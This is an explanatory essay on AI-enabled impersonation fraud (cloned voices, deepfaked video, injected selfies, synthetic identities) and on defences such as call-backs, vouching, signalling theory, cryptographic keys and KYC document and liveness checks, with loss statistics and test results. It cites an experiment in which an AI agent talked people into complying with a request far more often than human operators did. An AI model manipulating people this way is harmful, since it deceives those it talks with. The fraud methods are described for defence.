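# Relationship-based trust and vouching as defenses against AI impersonation fraud

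## Proving who someone is by papers and by acquaintance

Impersonation fraud means obtaining money, access or data by pretending to be a particular person or to hold a particular identity. Suppose a finance clerk at a building firm gets a call at ten to five on a Friday from someone who sounds like the managing director, a little rushed. The caller says that a supplier has changed banks, a delivery is stuck at the port, and £40,000 has to reach a new account before the weekend. The clerk has worked with the director for six years and knows the voice well, and now has to decide whether to send the money.

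If the caller is an impostor, this is CEO fraud, in which someone posing as an executive tells an employee to make a payment. It is also social engineering, which means getting past security by persuading people rather than breaking into machines. The impostor may be using a voice clone, a synthetic voice that software builds from recordings of a real person. A voice clone is one kind of deepfake, the general name for AI-made audio, video or images that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Because of voice clones, the clerk can no longer count on a familiar voice as good evidence that a familiar person is speaking.

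### What an identity check is for

People use "identity check" to mean at least three different things. An enrolment check, made when a firm or group first admits someone as a customer, employee or member, tests whether the identity exists and belongs to the person claiming it. A continuity check tests whether someone is the same person as before. A character check tests whether they will deal honestly.

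Confirming someone's legal name, recognising them as the same person as before, and knowing whether they are honest are different things, and one is often possible without the others. A swindler with a genuine passport is the person it names. A café regular everyone has called Mack for ten years is plainly the same man each morning, though nobody there knows his surname. A bank that enrols a thief on a stolen passport will afterwards correctly recognise the thief as the same customer every month.

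Papers help mainly with enrolment. In document-based verification, a person shows records from an institution, such as a passport, and the checker usually matches a photograph to a face. The institution has already done the harder part, which is to establish that Anna Kowalska exists. The checker only has to decide whether the passport is real and whether its holder is Anna. Banks and similar firms do this under a legal duty, known as know-your-customer (KYC), to identify their customers and assess the risk they pose. Anna's passport does not show whether she pays her debts.

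Acquaintance helps mainly with continuity, that is, with telling whether the caller is the same person the clerk has dealt with before. The clerk has never seen the director's birth certificate and doesn't need to. After six years, the clerk knows the director's voice, turns of phrase and habits, perhaps including the habit of never ringing the accounts department about suppliers. Relationship-based trust is reliance on a person because of past dealings with them, or with people who know them. The clerk has also learned a good deal about the director's character, but that knowledge is useful only if the caller is the director. Impersonation is profitable because an impostor who passes one test of continuity can then exploit trust that someone else earned.

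In vouching, one person (the voucher) tells another, who relies on the statement, that a third person is who they claim to be or can be trusted. "This is Anna, I was at school with her" is evidence of identity, while "Anna has rented from me for five years and never missed a payment" is evidence of character. A voucher may be able to vouch for only one of these, but a listener can easily assume the voucher means both.

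Only continuity is in doubt for the clerk. The standard advice is to hang up and call the director back on a number already on file. The clerk then relies on the phone number instead of the voice.

### Where trust comes from

Lynne Zucker's *Production of Trust* (1985), a study of the American economy between 1840 and 1920, distinguishes three sources of trust. Process-based trust comes from past dealings, as when a grocer gives credit to a customer who has always paid. Characteristics-based trust rests on shared traits such as family, religion or ethnic background. Institution-based trust rests on formal structures, such as professional licences or insurance schemes, that let people deal with each other while knowing almost nothing about one another. Zucker argues that immigration, internal migration and the turnover of firms left more and more Americans dealing with people they neither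 knew nor resembled, and that institutions developed to supply the missing trust.

The clerk's confidence in the director is process-based. A passport lets its holder carry institution-based trust from place to place. Vouching extends process-based trust by one link, from the people someone knows to the people *they* know. Shared characteristics are the weakest defence of these. The right accent or a mention of the right parish may still win trust, but relying on such signs excludes honest people who were born elsewhere, and an impostor with a good script can fake them fairly easily.

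The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that personal relations "are mainly responsible" for trust in economic life, more than general morality or arrangements such as contracts and authority. In *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust* (1987), Susan Shapiro recounts this argument and objects that Granovetter did not define trust. She focuses on the many dealings in which people have to rely on strangers they cannot know or watch.

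Later research suggests that institutions matter most when the parties have no history together, and that history matters most when a lot could go wrong. Bachmann (2007), in *Trust and institutions*, argued that institutions are useful early in a business relationship and when the parties need trust quickly. Schilke, Wiedenfels and colleagues, including Zucker (2017), in *Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty*, surveyed 392 buyer–seller relationships between firms and found that high uncertainty favours process-based trust, which is built through past dealings. These studies are about whether a business partner will perform, which is a question of character. They did not test whether the partner was an impostor, so they bear on impersonation only by analogy.

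Möllering (2005) argues that trust can be ordinary and easy to reach where rules, roles and routines are well established, although it still ends in a leap of faith. The clerk's situation on Friday fits this rather well. A request for payment from the managing director involves an established role and routine, so someone who can imitate the director benefits from that trust.

### How banks moved from introductions to papers

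Banks moved from acquaintance to papers within living memory. A new customer at a British bank once needed an introduction from an existing customer, or a referee whom the bank could ask. These checks did not always prevent fraud. In *Marfani v Midland Bank*, an English case of the late 1960s, an office manager opened an account under a false name on the word of an existing customer, who knew him only by that name and believed it was real. The office manager paid in a cheque for £3,000 that he had obtained by fraud from his employer, and drew out the money. The Court of Appeal held that the bank had not been negligent, although its staff had never asked for a passport.

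Introductions also scaled badly. Once most adults wanted an account, no manager could know everybody's referee, and people new to a town had nobody to introduce them. In 1990 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, recommended that banks identify customers from an official or other reliable document. The US Patriot Act of 2001 included a customer-identification requirement. The change helped migrants who had a passport but no local friends, and hurt people who had many local friends but no passport. Many banks have since moved the check from the branch counter to the customer's phone, so they now examine pictures of a document and a face.

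### What AI changed

Mimicry and forgery are old. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) notes that people have manipulated audio and video for decades, but that the tools for doing it well have only recently become widely available. Ashraf (2026) argues more strongly in *Synthetic Trust Attacks* that AI has industrialised an old crime, the manufacture of trust, rather than inventing a new one.

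Imitating a particular person's voice is now cheap. Twenty years ago, an impostor needed a gifted mimic who had studied the director to make the call to the clerk. In 2023 Microsoft researchers presented VALL-E, a system that imitates a speaker from a three-second recording, and commercial services now sell voice cloning for a few dollars a month. A voicemail greeting or a conference talk supplies enough material. A costly signal is one that people believe because it is harder for an impostor to produce than for the genuine person. A familiar voice used to be such a signal, but cloning has removed most of the difference in difficulty.

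Faces have also become unreliable proof of identity. In Hong Kong in January 2024, as Ashraf recounts, a finance worker transferred about HK$200 million after a video conference with deepfaked colleagues. Proof by papers is vulnerable too. In a foreword to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe criminals who use deepfakes and synthetic identities to open accounts. These criminals get past identity checks with "selfie injections", in which software feeds the bank's app a prepared image instead of the live camera's. The techniques are real, but both companies sell fraud detection and so have an interest in the threat sounding serious.

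Automated conversation may be the biggest change, because conversation used to take a person hours. Ashraf cites an experiment, *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, in which an AI agent and human operators each talked with people for a week and then made a request. People complied with the agent in 46 per cent of cases and with the humans in 18 per cent. The FBI describes investment fraudsters who generate thousands of conversations in this way, each different from the next. Software can ring a hundred clerks on the same Friday, whereas a human mimic could work on only one firm at a time, and the fraud pays if one clerk is in a hurry. The attacker usually causes the hurry by deliberately shortening the time the victim has to check, which Ashraf calls "decision compression".

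### What the loss figures count and miss

No official body publishes a clear figure for how much money impostors take. The closest available are the annual count of complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center and, outside the United States, figures such as those in *Targeting scams* (2026), from the Australian government's National Anti-Scam Centre. UK Finance, a trade body for banks and not an official source, is useful because it counts CEO fraud separately.

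| Body | Total for 2025 | Category nearest to CEO fraud | What goes into the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | $20.9 billion, up 26% | Business email compromise: $3.05 billion | Complaints from the public about internet crime |
| National Anti-Scam Centre | A$2.18 billion, up 7.8% | Payment redirection: A$166.8 million | Reports to five bodies, less the duplicates it could find |
| UK Finance | £1.28 billion, up 4% | CEO fraud: £5.6 million | Confirmed losses at member firms, card fraud included |

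Business email compromise covers more than CEO fraud. Criminals take over or imitate an email account, a phone number or a video meeting to redirect a payment, and they often pose as a supplier. The FBI separately reports losses of $2.13 billion to fake technical support and $798 million to fake government officials. Together with business email compromise, these make up almost $6 billion, or 29 per cent of all reported losses. This total is only a rough guide to the scale of impersonation fraud, because FBI analysts assign each complaint a single crime type and classify an impostor's sale of a fake investment as investment fraud.

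For 2025 the FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of all reported losses. Most of that, $632 million, was investment fraud. AI-related business email compromise accounted for 135 complaints and $30 million, or 1 per cent of losses from that type of fraud. "Distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, accounted for a little over $5 million. These figures are uncertain because the FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. A clerk fooled by a good voice clone may never learn that the voice was fake, and the FBI says many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. Other victims may blame AI wrongly. The true share could be much higher than 4 per cent, but it cannot be determined from these data.

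The National Anti-Scam Centre cites a national survey in which almost 30 per cent of people who had experienced a scam did not report it, and adds that many of them probably lost little or nothing. The Consumer Federation of America, a campaign group, thinks underreporting is much greater. It puts true American losses at $148.2 billion, over seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Its estimate for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's. The federation seems to have multiplied the FBI's doubtful AI figure by the same factor it used for total losses, so its estimate is no better evidence about AI than the complaints are.

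Recorded CEO fraud in Britain has fallen despite cheap voice clones. UK Finance counted 461 cases in 2021, 277 in 2024 and 197 in 2025, and losses halved in 2025. Losses to criminals who pose as police or bank staff fell by 18 per cent. UK Finance gives much of the credit to public campaigns and to warnings shown during payment. It also mentions confirmation of payee, in which the bank compares the name the payer types with the name on the receiving account. That check would have a fair chance of stopping the clerk's £40,000 payment however good the voice was.

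This evidence has limits. UK Finance counts only frauds that succeeded, so its figures cannot show whether attempts rose or fell. Britain's recorded loss to CEO fraud in 2025 was also small enough that a single large case could have changed it greatly. The Hong Kong transfer, at roughly £20 million, was worth more than three times that total. Australian losses to payment redirection rose by 9.3 per cent the same year. The British frauds that grew were investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams, in which the victim intends to pay the person who is cheating them. Victims of romance scams made 9.7 payments on average, so by the later payments the fraudster was an acquaintance.

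Neither papers nor acquaintance can simply take over where the other fails, because criminals can forge a document, copy a voice and, with some patience, build a relationship from nothing. The clerk and the bank need to know which checks still separate the genuine person from an impostor, how much those checks cost, how much delay they add, and how many honest people they turn away.

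## When a sign of identity is too costly to fake

The clerk needs a sign that the real director can give easily and an impostor cannot. Since the 1970s, economists have studied signs of this kind among job applicants, and biologists have studied them among animals choosing mates.

### Job applicants and peacocks

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) described an employer who cannot see how productive an applicant will be and has to judge by visible attributes. He used "signals" for attributes that applicants can change by spending money, time or effort, such as education, and "indices" for those they cannot change, such as age.

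Spence's example has two groups of workers, with each worker in the first group worth 1 to the employer and each in the second worth 2. Reaching education level *y* costs a first-group worker *y* and a second-group worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has reached a threshold *t*, and 1 to everyone else. A first-group worker who studies up to the threshold is left with 2 − *t*, and one who does not study keeps 1, so studying is worthwhile only if *t* is below 1. A second-group worker who studies is left with 2 − *t*/2, so studying is worthwhile as long as *t* is below 2. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the second group studies, and the employer can tell the groups apart perfectly, even though education in this example makes nobody more productive. If the threshold is below 1, everyone studies, and if it is above 2, nobody does, so in both cases the employer learns nothing.

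Education works as a signal only because it costs one group more than the other. If it cost both the same, they would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart. The employer learns nothing new if the threshold rises from 1.1 to 1.9, but the second group's cost goes from 0.55 to 0.95. Likewise, an identity check can become more tiresome for honest people without becoming better at stopping impostors.

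Spence limited the argument to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so it is mainly about dealing with strangers. An unverified caller is also a stranger, even to the clerk.

In biology, Zahavi (1975) suggested in *Mate Selection* that traits such as the peacock's train are a handicap to survival, and that females can use them to test a male's quality. Grafen (1990), in *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, modeled the idea mathematically, with males choosing how much to advertise and females inferring quality from the advertising. The signal works in that model only if advertising harms the male who does it, and extra advertising harms a better male less than a worse one.

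Many biologists concluded from this that signals are honest because they are costly. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, think that this was a mistake and that Grafen misread his own model. On their account, signals are honest because *cheating* is costly, and an honest animal may bear no cost. They want to drop the handicap principle altogether. Fraud prevention doesn't depend on that stronger claim, but their reading of the mathematics is relevant to it because a bank or finance department would like a check that costs honest people little and impostors a lot.

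### The impostor's calculation

Bacharach and Gambetta (2001) applied this reasoning to trust between people in *Trust as Type Detection* and its companion chapter, *Trust in Signs*. They call the hidden qualities that make someone trustworthy *krypta* and the visible signs of those qualities *manifesta*. Anyone deciding whether to trust a person must therefore first decide whether to trust the signs. A mimic displays the signs without having the qualities. In impersonation fraud, the hidden quality is being the person the caller claims to be.

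A sign separates genuine people from impostors when two things are true. Showing it must be worth the trouble for the genuine person, and faking it must not pay for the impostor. Faking pays when

*chance of success × prize > cost of faking + chance of being caught × punishment*

with the punishment expressed as the sum the impostor would pay to avoid it.

Suppose an impostor has a 2 per cent chance of getting $500,000 out of a company, so that an attempt is worth $10,000 on average. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that an impostor on the telephone, perhaps in another country, runs almost no risk of arrest, while one who walks into the office has a 10 per cent chance of arrest and would pay $200,000 to avoid prison.

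| Attempt | Average winnings | Cost of faking | Expected punishment | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call by a skilled human mimic | $10,000 | $20,000 | About $0 | −$10,000 |
| Call with a voice clone | $10,000 | $50 | About $0 | $9,950 |
| Visit in person with a forged badge | $10,000 | $1,000 | $20,000 | −$11,000 |

In the first two rows, speaking on the telephone costs the director nothing. The director's voice was a good sign of identity only because imitating it cost $20,000, and the current cost of $50 is too little to deter a fraudster. The clone would be worth trying even if it worked only once in 9,000 calls. Limiting what the clerk may pay out on the strength of a call helps less than one might expect, because at a 2 per cent chance of success the limit would have to fall to $2,500 to make the clone unprofitable.

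Cheap attempts are also easy to repeat. An impostor who calls a hundred firms with a cloned voice spends $5,000 and has about an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. Ten visits in person give an 18 per cent chance of at least one success and a 65 per cent chance of at least one arrest.

Physical presence is a strong sign of identity only where somebody checks the visitor. The visit in the example is unprofitable partly because it is assumed to have the same 2 per cent chance of success as a call. If staff habitually trust anyone with a badge, so that a visitor succeeds one time in ten, the visit is worth $50,000 and the risk of arrest no longer deters the fraudster.

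People check more carefully when they expect more fraud. *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry* (2013) models this as a game between mimics and the people they try to deceive. When mimics are rare, their targets stop checking and mimicry becomes worthwhile again, until it is common enough that targets check carefully and it stops being worthwhile. The rate of mimicry therefore settles at a level that depends on how much the targets care about catching mimics, not on the mimics' own preferences. Fairly accurate checks can keep mimicry rare even when the stakes are as high as in a genocide. For a finance department, this implies that several years without a fraud attempt make the next one more likely to succeed.

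### What happens when AI makes a signal cheap

*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2025) uses signalling theory to explain why AI damages so many ordinary social practices. A "mental proof" is an action that gives others good evidence about the mind of the person who performs it, such as a long, specific apology to a friend. Writing one takes effort, which suggests that the writer values the friendship, and some understanding of what went wrong, which a careless friend would lack. A chatbot can now produce the same apology from a short prompt.

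How much AI weakens a signal depends on whose effort it reduces. If AI halves the effort for sincere and insincere people alike, the signal keeps some of its force because faking it is still harder. But the signal is worthless if AI makes faking it as easy as sending it sincerely. Voice cloning comes close to this, because talking already took the director no effort and AI could only help the impostor.

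Wojtowicz and DeDeo expect people without connections to suffer most. A student in a country with no working system of credentials could once get a busy professor's attention with a thoughtful email. The professor now has reason to doubt such an email, while a student from a well-known university can still point to the university.

Honest people can end up worse off even when AI saves them work. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) shows this with a small model of recommendation letters. A professor has a student who is equally likely to be strong or typical, and only the professor knows which. A weak letter takes no effort to write, and a strong letter takes 4 units of effort. The professor gains 10 units if an employer hires a strong student and 6 if the employer hires a typical one. The employer gains 1 unit from hiring a strong student and loses 2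 from hiring a typical one.

If the professor wrote strong letters only for strong students, the employer would always believe them. The professor would then be tempted to write one for a typical student too, because the gain of 6 would outweigh the effort of 4. But if every student got a strong letter, the employer would lose money on average by believing them. In equilibrium, the professor writes strong letters for every strong student and half of the typical ones, so a student with a strong letter has a two-thirds chance of being strong. The employer breaks even on average by hiring at those odds, and hires these students two-thirds of the time. The professor's average gain from writing a strong letter for a typical student is then two-thirds of 6, or 4, which only offsets the effort.

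Now suppose AI cuts the cost of a strong letter from 4 to 1. To keep the professor from writing strong letters for everyone, the employer has to act on only one in six of them. A strong student's chance of getting the job falls from 2/3 to 1/6, and the professor's average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3, despite the easier writing. The letters are as accurate as they were before. The employer simply acts on them less often. The professor would be better off promising to write without AI, but no employer could check the promise. (The model also has an outcome in which employers ignore letters completely, with or without AI.)

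The same thing could easily happen to directors with real emergencies. If a voice on the telephone costs $50 to fake, a careful firm will refuse or delay many urgent telephone requests, including genuine ones. Statistics on fraud losses don't include the harm from these refusals and delays.

### The evidence from cover letters

The best field evidence that AI weakens a signal comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250. In more than 99.9 per cent of the applications, the worker had never worked for that employer before.

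Galdin and Silbert had a language model score the proposals on nine criteria. They gave double weight to the five about how closely the worker had tailored the proposal to the job, and they treated copied-and-pasted proposals as not tailored at all. They could also see from the site's click records how long workers took to apply after opening a job advertisement.

Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a price cut of about $26. Employers had good reason to care, because workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it more and were also more likely to complete the job successfully. The average worker spent only about a minute and a half on a proposal, so a signal can evidently be useful without taking much time.

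Galdin and Silbert estimated that by spring 2024 the same improvement in a proposal was worth only $6 to $15, depending on the method. Tailoring no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, workers had spent *less* time on the better-tailored ones.

They then simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information and everything else stays as it was before ChatGPT. Employers hire the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Ratings and other visible facts about workers do little to make up for the lost information, because they account for only about 3 per cent of the estimated differences in ability. The real market had not lost the signal completely in 2024, when employers still paid something for a good proposal.

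Other research supports this. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used data from Freelancer.com, and estimated that the link between the quality of a cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by about half after an AI writing tool arrived. Employers gave more weight to work histories instead, moving from a costly signal to a record of past dealings, which newcomers lack. Abbas Nejad and colleagues (2026), in *Labor market signals*, found that AI improved the letters of weaker applicants most but did not get them more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that recruiters care little about.

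The mechanism carries over to impersonation, although none of this research measures fraud and a weak applicant with a polished letter is not an impostor. People relied on a sign because it took some effort to produce. AI removed that effort, and the sign lost much of its value within about two years.

Employers on Freelancer.com read many proposals and soon find out who can do the work, so they had ample opportunity to adjust. People who read ordinary messages seem slower to do so. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email and give their impression of the sender. Participants who knew that AI had written the message thought much worse of the sender. Those who heard nothing about AI were as favourable as those who knew that a person had written every word, although 46 per cent of the sample had used AI to write messages in the previous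 two weeks. People were still too generous when explicitly reminded that the sender might have used AI. They had no money at stake and no reason to suspect fraud, so a finance clerk may well be warier. The result is still worrying, because impostors do best when a sign has become easy to fake but people still trust it.

### When imitation is cheap but not free

Two theoretical papers from 2026 model what happens when AI makes good work cheaper to imitate but still not free. In one, *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026), workers can buy AI output and pass it off as their own. Employers may still be able to tell able workers from less able ones, but as weaker workers buy better output, the most able have to do more to stand out. Unless AI is very cheap, they end up working harder than they did before it existed. If AI is abundant and workers can also sell their output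 elsewhere, what they submit no longer depends on how hard they worked.

Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, also finds that easier imitation raises the standard, sometimes by so much that the extra effort outweighs what AI saves. His model adds a "hard signal" that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. Able applicants rely on the hard signal first, and add polished written work only if the trial is too short to deter imitators. If standing out takes more effort than it is worth, applicants may all submit the same thing, and the employer learns nothing from it.

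More supervised testing often helps, but Vaccari shows that it can leave the employer knowing less than before, because a company selling AI assistance may respond by switching from able customers to weaker ones.

Some institutions have gone back to signals that are hard to fake. Cetemen and Ozdenoren mention the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, which cited security when it moved its remote exams to test centres, wherever it had them, from March 2026. They also cite an experiment at a British university in which examiners missed 94 per cent of AI-written exam answers. A bank similarly requires customers to appear in person when it asks them to come into the branch before a large transfer.

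### Keys that cost nothing to use

Cryptographic keys look like a counterexample to this. Suppose the director's phone holds a long secret number, and the firm's computer holds a matching public number. When the director asks for a payment, the computer sends the phone a new random number. The phone uses its secret to compute a reply, and the computer checks the reply against the public number. This takes less than a second and almost no effort from the director, yet the firm has excellent reason to believe the reply. Forging a reply without the secret would take far more computing power than anyone has, and a recording of an old reply is useless because the random number changes every time.

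This is a good objection to the slogan that a signal must be costly, but not to the earlier condition, which requires only that faking bring no net benefit. A key meets that condition better than a peacock's train does, because the honest user gives up nothing. Számadó and colleagues would presumably call it an ordinary honest signal.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo classify such keys separately, as "proofs of knowledge", in which someone shows that they know a secret without having to reveal it. In a sound proof, a person who knows the secret can always convince the checker, and a person who does not almost never can. AI undermines many everyday proofs of knowledge, such as a well-informed answer in a job interview, because a chatbot can supply the answer, but it cannot supply a secret number that exists only on the director's phone.

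The key proves only that somebody has the phone and can unlock it. The cost of faking in the formula is the cost of the *cheapest* way in, and an impostor may have easier options than breaking the mathematics. The impostor might steal the phone or trick the director into approving the request. They might also call the technical help desk in the director's voice, report the phone lost, and ask the staff to register a new one. Or they could tell the clerk that the system is down. If the clerk then accepts a familiar voice instead, the cost of faking is back to $50, and the firm has gained very little from its keys.

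### Which signs AI makes cheaper to fake

AI has made some of the signs people use to tell a genuine person from an impostor much easier to fake, but has had far less effect on others.

| Sign | What faking it takes | Does AI cut the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | A recording and cloning software | Yes, almost to nothing |
| Writing style | Some of the person's messages to imitate | Yes, almost to nothing once the impostor has the messages |
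| Time spent | Hours of conversation with each target | Yes for the hours, but not for the weeks or months of waiting |
| Physical presence | Travel, a disguise or forged badge, and a risk of arrest | Very little |
| Money at stake | A sum that the impostor loses on discovery | No |
| Cryptographic key | Theft of the key, or a person who can be talked into bypassing it | No for breaking the key, yes for the talking |

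A voice used to be close to what Spence called an index, because people could do little to change their own. Cloning now lets anyone choose a voice. The same is probably true of writing style, though the cover-letter research is only indirect evidence, because it is about careful writing in general and not about imitating one person's emails.

Automated conversation has made it much easier for fraudsters to spend a long time gaining someone's trust, but no software can create a six-year acquaintance in an afternoon.

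Physical presence works well as a sign of identity because an impostor can be in only one place at a time and the police can arrest them there. It works less well if the organiser of the fraud stays abroad and sends somebody expendable, because the organiser then takes most of the money while someone else risks arrest.

Requiring a deposit can make up for a sign of identity that has become cheap to fake. In the example with the $500,000 prize, a cloned call is no longer profitable if the caller must first deposit about $10,200 and loses it whenever the attempt fails. A third party can take on the risk instead, for example by vouching for the caller and agreeing to cover any loss. A deposit protects less against a criminal who can pay it with stolen money.

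These last two signs also turn away the largest number of honest people. A director who is travelling cannot come to the office, and a customer who is housebound or lives three hours from the nearest branch may be unable to make the trip. Many honest customers do not have $10,200 to put down, and staff at the counter cannot tell them from an impostor who has decided the attempt is not worth the money.

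## How document checks work and where AI defeats them

Many banks no longer ask new customers to visit a branch. Instead, the customer photographs a passport or driving licence with a phone, takes a selfie, and often has an account within minutes. The bank runs several checks on the pictures and the details that come with them. AI has made some of these checks much easier to pass but has made little difference to others.

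### What the rules require

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), whose standards most countries apply, does not require banks to meet new customers in person. Its standards used to list remote dealings as an example of potentially higher risk. FATF (2025) narrowed the example to cases where a firm had not taken suitable precautions, because remote dealings had become normal and digital identity systems could reduce the risk. Later that year, FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* warned that criminals were using deepfakes to get past these systems.

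The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) for American federal agencies, and private identity services seek certification against them. The volume on enrolment, SP 800-63A-4, grades evidence as "fair", "strong" or "superior", according to how carefully the issuer checked the holder and how well others can verify the evidence. A mobile phone account can be fair evidence, a driving licence is usually strong, and a passport with a chip can be superior. The guidelines also define three levels of proof.

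| Level | Evidence | Where the check happens | Attacks it should limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One item of any grade | Remotely or in person | Mass automated enrolment, invented identities, use of leaked personal data |
| 2 | One superior item, two strong ones, or one strong and one fair | Remotely or in person | Targeted attacks as well, with basic forgery, stolen documents or simple social engineering |
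| 3 | As for level 2, plus a stored biometric sample such as a fingerprint | In person, or at a supervised kiosk | Advanced forgery, theft and social engineering |

A check by phone can therefore reach level 2 at most. When American banks enrol a customer, the law requires them to form a "reasonable belief" that they know who the customer is, but they do not have to meet any particular NIST level.

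### Checking the details and the document

Suppose Anna Kowalska opens a bank account on her phone, and an impostor tries to open one in her name. The bank first collects a name, a date of birth, an address and usually a government ID number, and checks that they all belong to one person. This step stops few impostors, because criminals can buy leaked personal data.

An impostor can also invent a customer by combining real and made-up details into a synthetic identity. Because the person does not exist, no real customer will receive an unexpected letter from the bank and complain. Police in one country told FATF that criminals had opened bank accounts and got past facial recognition using "hybrid" identities, which mixed a victim's details with a suspect's.

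The bank next compares the details on the document with an independent record, such as a licensing authority's. This should expose a made-up name or number, but it does not expose a thief who has copied Anna's details correctly, so the bank also uses software to check whether the document is real. The software examines the layout and security features, and checks that the printed details match those in the barcode or machine-readable strip.

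An impostor who applies to a bank through a phone app needs only a convincing picture of an identity card, where a forger once had to make a card that would pass a clerk's inspection. In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit told banks that criminals were using generative AI to alter or create images of driving licences and passports (FinCEN, 2024). NIST therefore requires the app to photograph the document live and check that a physical document is in front of the camera.

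Independent tests of the software are discouraging. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested seven document-checking systems on licences from Maryland and California and on fakes from its investigators' laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven accepted too many fakes and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only one system met the department's minimum standards for both. Another rejected just 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 per cent of fakes. The worst rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and accepted over 10 per cent of fakes, so a fake was at least three times as likely to pass as a genuine document. The results cover forged documents in general and do not show whether AI-made images pass more or less often than other fakes.

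NIST's limits are fairly loose. Software may accept up to 10 per cent of fakes and reject up to 10 per cent of genuine documents. Biometric Update reported that this standard comes from an earlier round of DHS tests. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a bank and 100 of them are forgers. Software that only just meets both limits stops 90 forgers and lets in 10, but it also stops 990 honest people. Eleven out of every twelve people it rejects are honest, so the bank can hardly treat a rejection as proof of crime. The bank will probably let rejected applicants try again, including the forgers. If each try had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, a forger would have a 65 per cent chance of getting in within ten tries.

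### Matching the face

The bank now has to decide whether the applicant is the person on the document. Software compares the face in the selfie with the face in the document's photograph and accepts the pair if they are similar enough.

Selfie matching is the most accurate of the remote checks. DHS tested 16 matching systems with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Ten met all the minimum standards and five met stricter goals, but three failed to recognise the genuine person more than half the time. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that, on the median system, false matches were 11 times as common when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. At that ratio, a system that wrongly accepts one stranger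 in 10,000 would accept about one in 900 demographically similar strangers, and a sensible criminal would use the document of someone similar. Only seven of the 16 systems kept such errors acceptably low.

AI can defeat face matching even when the software works correctly. An impostor can doctor Anna's licence to show their own photograph, which the software will correctly match to their face. An impostor who has Anna's real licence can use a face swap to put her face over theirs on video, and the software will correctly match that face to the licence. More accurate matching would not stop either method. The first succeeds when the document check misses the altered photograph, and the second when the bank fails to notice that the face on the video is artificial.

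### Checking that the face is live

A liveness check is meant to confirm that a living person is in front of the camera. An active check requires the applicant to do something, such as turn their head, while a passive one only analyses the images. Both are designed to detect signs of a *presentation attack*, in which the impostor holds a photograph, screen or mask up to a real camera.

NIST requires remote liveness checks to let through fewer than 7 per cent of presentation attacks. DHS tested 18 systems, 12 passive and six active. Only one passive system met the department's minimum standard for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. That system let through 1.7 per cent of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5 per cent of genuine people. Three active systems met the standard. One stopped every attack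 but rejected about 6 per cent of genuine people. Another let through 3.3 per cent of attacks, rejected 4.8 per cent of genuine people and took 23 seconds.

An *injection attack* bypasses the camera and feeds a prepared or computer-generated video directly into the software. The video has no paper edge or screen glare for a liveness check to detect, and the face in it can blink and turn on request. The same method can be used to submit a fake image of a document.

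According to NIST, every kind of remote enrolment is vulnerable to injection, including a video call with a trained member of staff. Liveness checks help somewhat, because the injected video still has to look like a live person, but NIST does not consider them sufficient. It also requires services to look for signs of a simulated camera or a tampered phone, protect the connection, and analyse the pictures for traces of manipulation. Staff on video calls must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between their face and the camera, which some face-swapping software handles badly. This defence will probably weaken as the software improves. Evidence that the pictures came from a particular physical camera should remain useful for longer, because it does not depend on how good the fake looks.

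Standards bodies have begun to treat injection as a separate problem. iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection* summarises a European specification that covers how to plan tests for it. In 2026 the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines, added injection detection to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. The DHS tests covered documents, face matching and presentation attacks, so a bank cannot infer from a good result that a product will stop injected video.

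If a document check accepts 10 per cent of fakes and a liveness check accepts 7 per cent, an impostor has a 0.7 per cent chance of passing both only if the two checks fail independently. They may not, because both rely on pictures from the applicant's own phone, and an impostor who controls what the phone sends can attack them together.

### Screening and later monitoring

Before it opens the account, the bank compares the customer's name with lists of people under sanctions and of politicians and others whose position carries a risk of corruption. This screening can catch a sanctioned person who applies under their own name. But an impostor will almost always pass without needing AI, because they will have picked a victim with a clean record or invented a person with no record.

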